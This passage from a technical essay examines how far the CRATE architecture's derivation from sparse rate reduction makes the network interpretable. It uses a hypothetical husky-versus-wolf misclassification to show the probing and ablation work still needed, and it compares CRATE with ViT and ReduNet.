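None of these descriptions identifies what a trained head uses the operation for. For example, a head that groups patches of fur and one that groups patches of sky both increase $f$.

### From layers to the whole network

Understanding every part of a system is not enough to understand the system. An engineer can build any digital circuit from NAND gates, each of which outputs 0 only when both of its inputs are 1. That rule fully describes the gate, but whether a chip made from millions of them plays chess or sorts email depends on how they are connected. In CRATE, the arrangement of the layers is simple and public, but what the network computes depends on its learned matrices, just as what the chip does depends on its wiring.

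Deriving the layers from an objective explains especially little about the output when the model is a classifier. Sparse rate reduction contains no class labels, so it can't by itself favour one label over another. The final linear classifier chooses the label, and it takes only the class token as input. In CRATE-Base, it has 768 weights for each of 1,000 classes. The derivation treats the class token as just another vector to compress.

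At the end of their longer paper, Yu and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the layers that existing large AI models are unlikely to do anything beyond mechanical compression and interpolation of data. This would not follow even if every layer of those models did compress its input. A description of each step places few limits on what many steps can do together, as the NAND gate example shows.

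### A misclassified photograph

Suppose CRATE-Base labels a photograph of a Siberian husky in the snow as a timber wolf (both are ImageNet-1K classes), and an investigator wants to know whether the model relied on the snow or on the dog's face.

The investigator can start at the output. If $z_{\text{class}}$ is the final class token and $w_{\text{wolf}}$ and $w_{\text{husky}}$ are the classifier's weights, the wolf wins by

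$$(w_{\text{wolf}} - w_{\text{husky}})^\top z_{\text{class}},$$

apart from any constant offsets and final normalization. This is a sum of 768 terms. The ReLU in the last layer sets some entries of the token to zero, which leaves fewer terms to examine. Say that entry 41 contributes most of the wolf's lead. From the derivation, the investigator knows that this entry is, roughly, a coefficient on column 41 of the last dictionary. The description is rough because most of the old token carries over. Nothing in the derivation links column 41 to snow, fur or faces.

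| Question | What follows from the derivation | What the investigator still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Which patches influenced the class token in a given head? | The attention weights, where a large weight indicates a high dot product between projections | Find out what those patches had already absorbed from others in earlier layers |
| What does the head's subspace represent? | It should contain a group of related tokens | Collect patches with long projections onto it and see what they have in common |
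| What does entry 41 represent? | Roughly, how much of one dictionary column is present | Find photographs with a high value and test the resulting description on new ones |
| Did any layer behave unusually? | Expected trends in $R^c$ and sparsity, to compare with those for other photographs | Test whether the unusual behaviour affected the label |
| Could the model tell the animal was a husky at an earlier stage? | No answer | Train a probe on the tokens of each layer |
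| Did the snow cause the mistake? | No answer | Replace the snow with grass, or switch off entry 41, and see whether the label changes |

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property, such as the breed of a dog, from a network's internal vectors. It can show that a layer contains this information, but the network may not use it, so the investigator also needs ablation, which means removing or switching off a component and observing the effect. If the label changes to husky when grass replaces the snow, the background affected the label. If switching off entry 41 has the same effect, the background probably affected the label through that entry, and the investigator can then trace which heads and patches produced the entry.

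An investigator would follow almost the same procedure for a ViT, which also has attention weights and a linear classifier. CRATE makes two steps easier. Each attention weight depends on a single projection, so it is simpler to interpret than a weight that depends on separate queries and keys. CRATE also has expected trends in compactness and sparsity, which the investigator can compare with measurements at every layer. But the measurements could look normal for this photograph, because a representation of a husky that contains a wolf's features can be just as compact and sparse as one that contains a husky's.

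ReduNet would leave fewer questions open. Its estimated class memberships would show at which layer the estimate for wolf rose above the estimate for husky, and the matrix $C_k$ for wolves comes directly from the training photographs of wolves. The investigator could then check those photographs for snow, but would still need an experiment to confirm that snow caused the mistake. However, ReduNet has not performed competitively on large datasets, so few people would have one to investigate.

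### The case for derived architectures

The best argument for CRATE's design is that it leads to testable predictions about the network's layers. Even if some of them are false, the network is easier to study than one whose design leads to no such predictions. Yu and colleagues point out that researchers can usually evaluate an empirically designed network only by its final performance, while in CRATE they can check whether individual layers meet their design objective. Hu and colleagues' finding that attention raises $R^c$ counts as a criticism only because, according to the derivation, $R^c$ should fall. They also note that their sparse rate reduction measure isn't properly defined for a standard transformer.

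These predictions can also help locate a failure. If $R^c$ stopped falling at the eighth layer of a new model, its designers would know to look first at that layer's attention block. A ViT's designers could compare its layers with those of a model that works, but they would have no stated target for any layer. This only works if the predictions are right, and those for attention need revising before they can be used this way.

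The intended geometry also helps with interpretation. If tokens do lie near a few subspaces, simple linear tools such as principal component analysis are well suited to studying them. If codes are sparse, each token has fewer active entries to examine. Investigators still have to work out what the entries mean, but sparsity reduces that work, and the somewhat higher neuron scores of CRATE's language models are consistent with this.

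A derivation can also guide changes to the design. The standard masked autoencoder, for example, pairs a large encoder with a much smaller decoder. Yu and colleagues call this "conceptually messier" and give CRATE a decoder of the same size as its encoder, because in their theory decoding is the reverse of encoding. The same approach produced the causal version of CRATE for text. But some design choices do not follow from the theory, including CRATE's free output matrix and CRATE-α's separate output dictionary.

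Defenders could reply that the word "mathematically" limits the original claim to the form of the operations, and that Yu and colleagues never promised to say what each head or neuron represents. This fits their experiments, where they treat the search for meaningful heads as a separate, post hoc task. It is harder to reconcile with their statement that the learned representation is also fully interpretable. In an appendix, they say more modestly that their principles could lead to "far superior and more interpretable network architectures", which treats interpretability as a matter of degree.

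Buchanan and colleagues also use more cautious wording in the preface to their textbook, where they describe their deductive approach as complementary to the trial and error of current practice. They write that deep networks "can all be mathematically interpreted" as optimization algorithms. Unlike the claim of full interpretability, this allows other interpretations of the same network.
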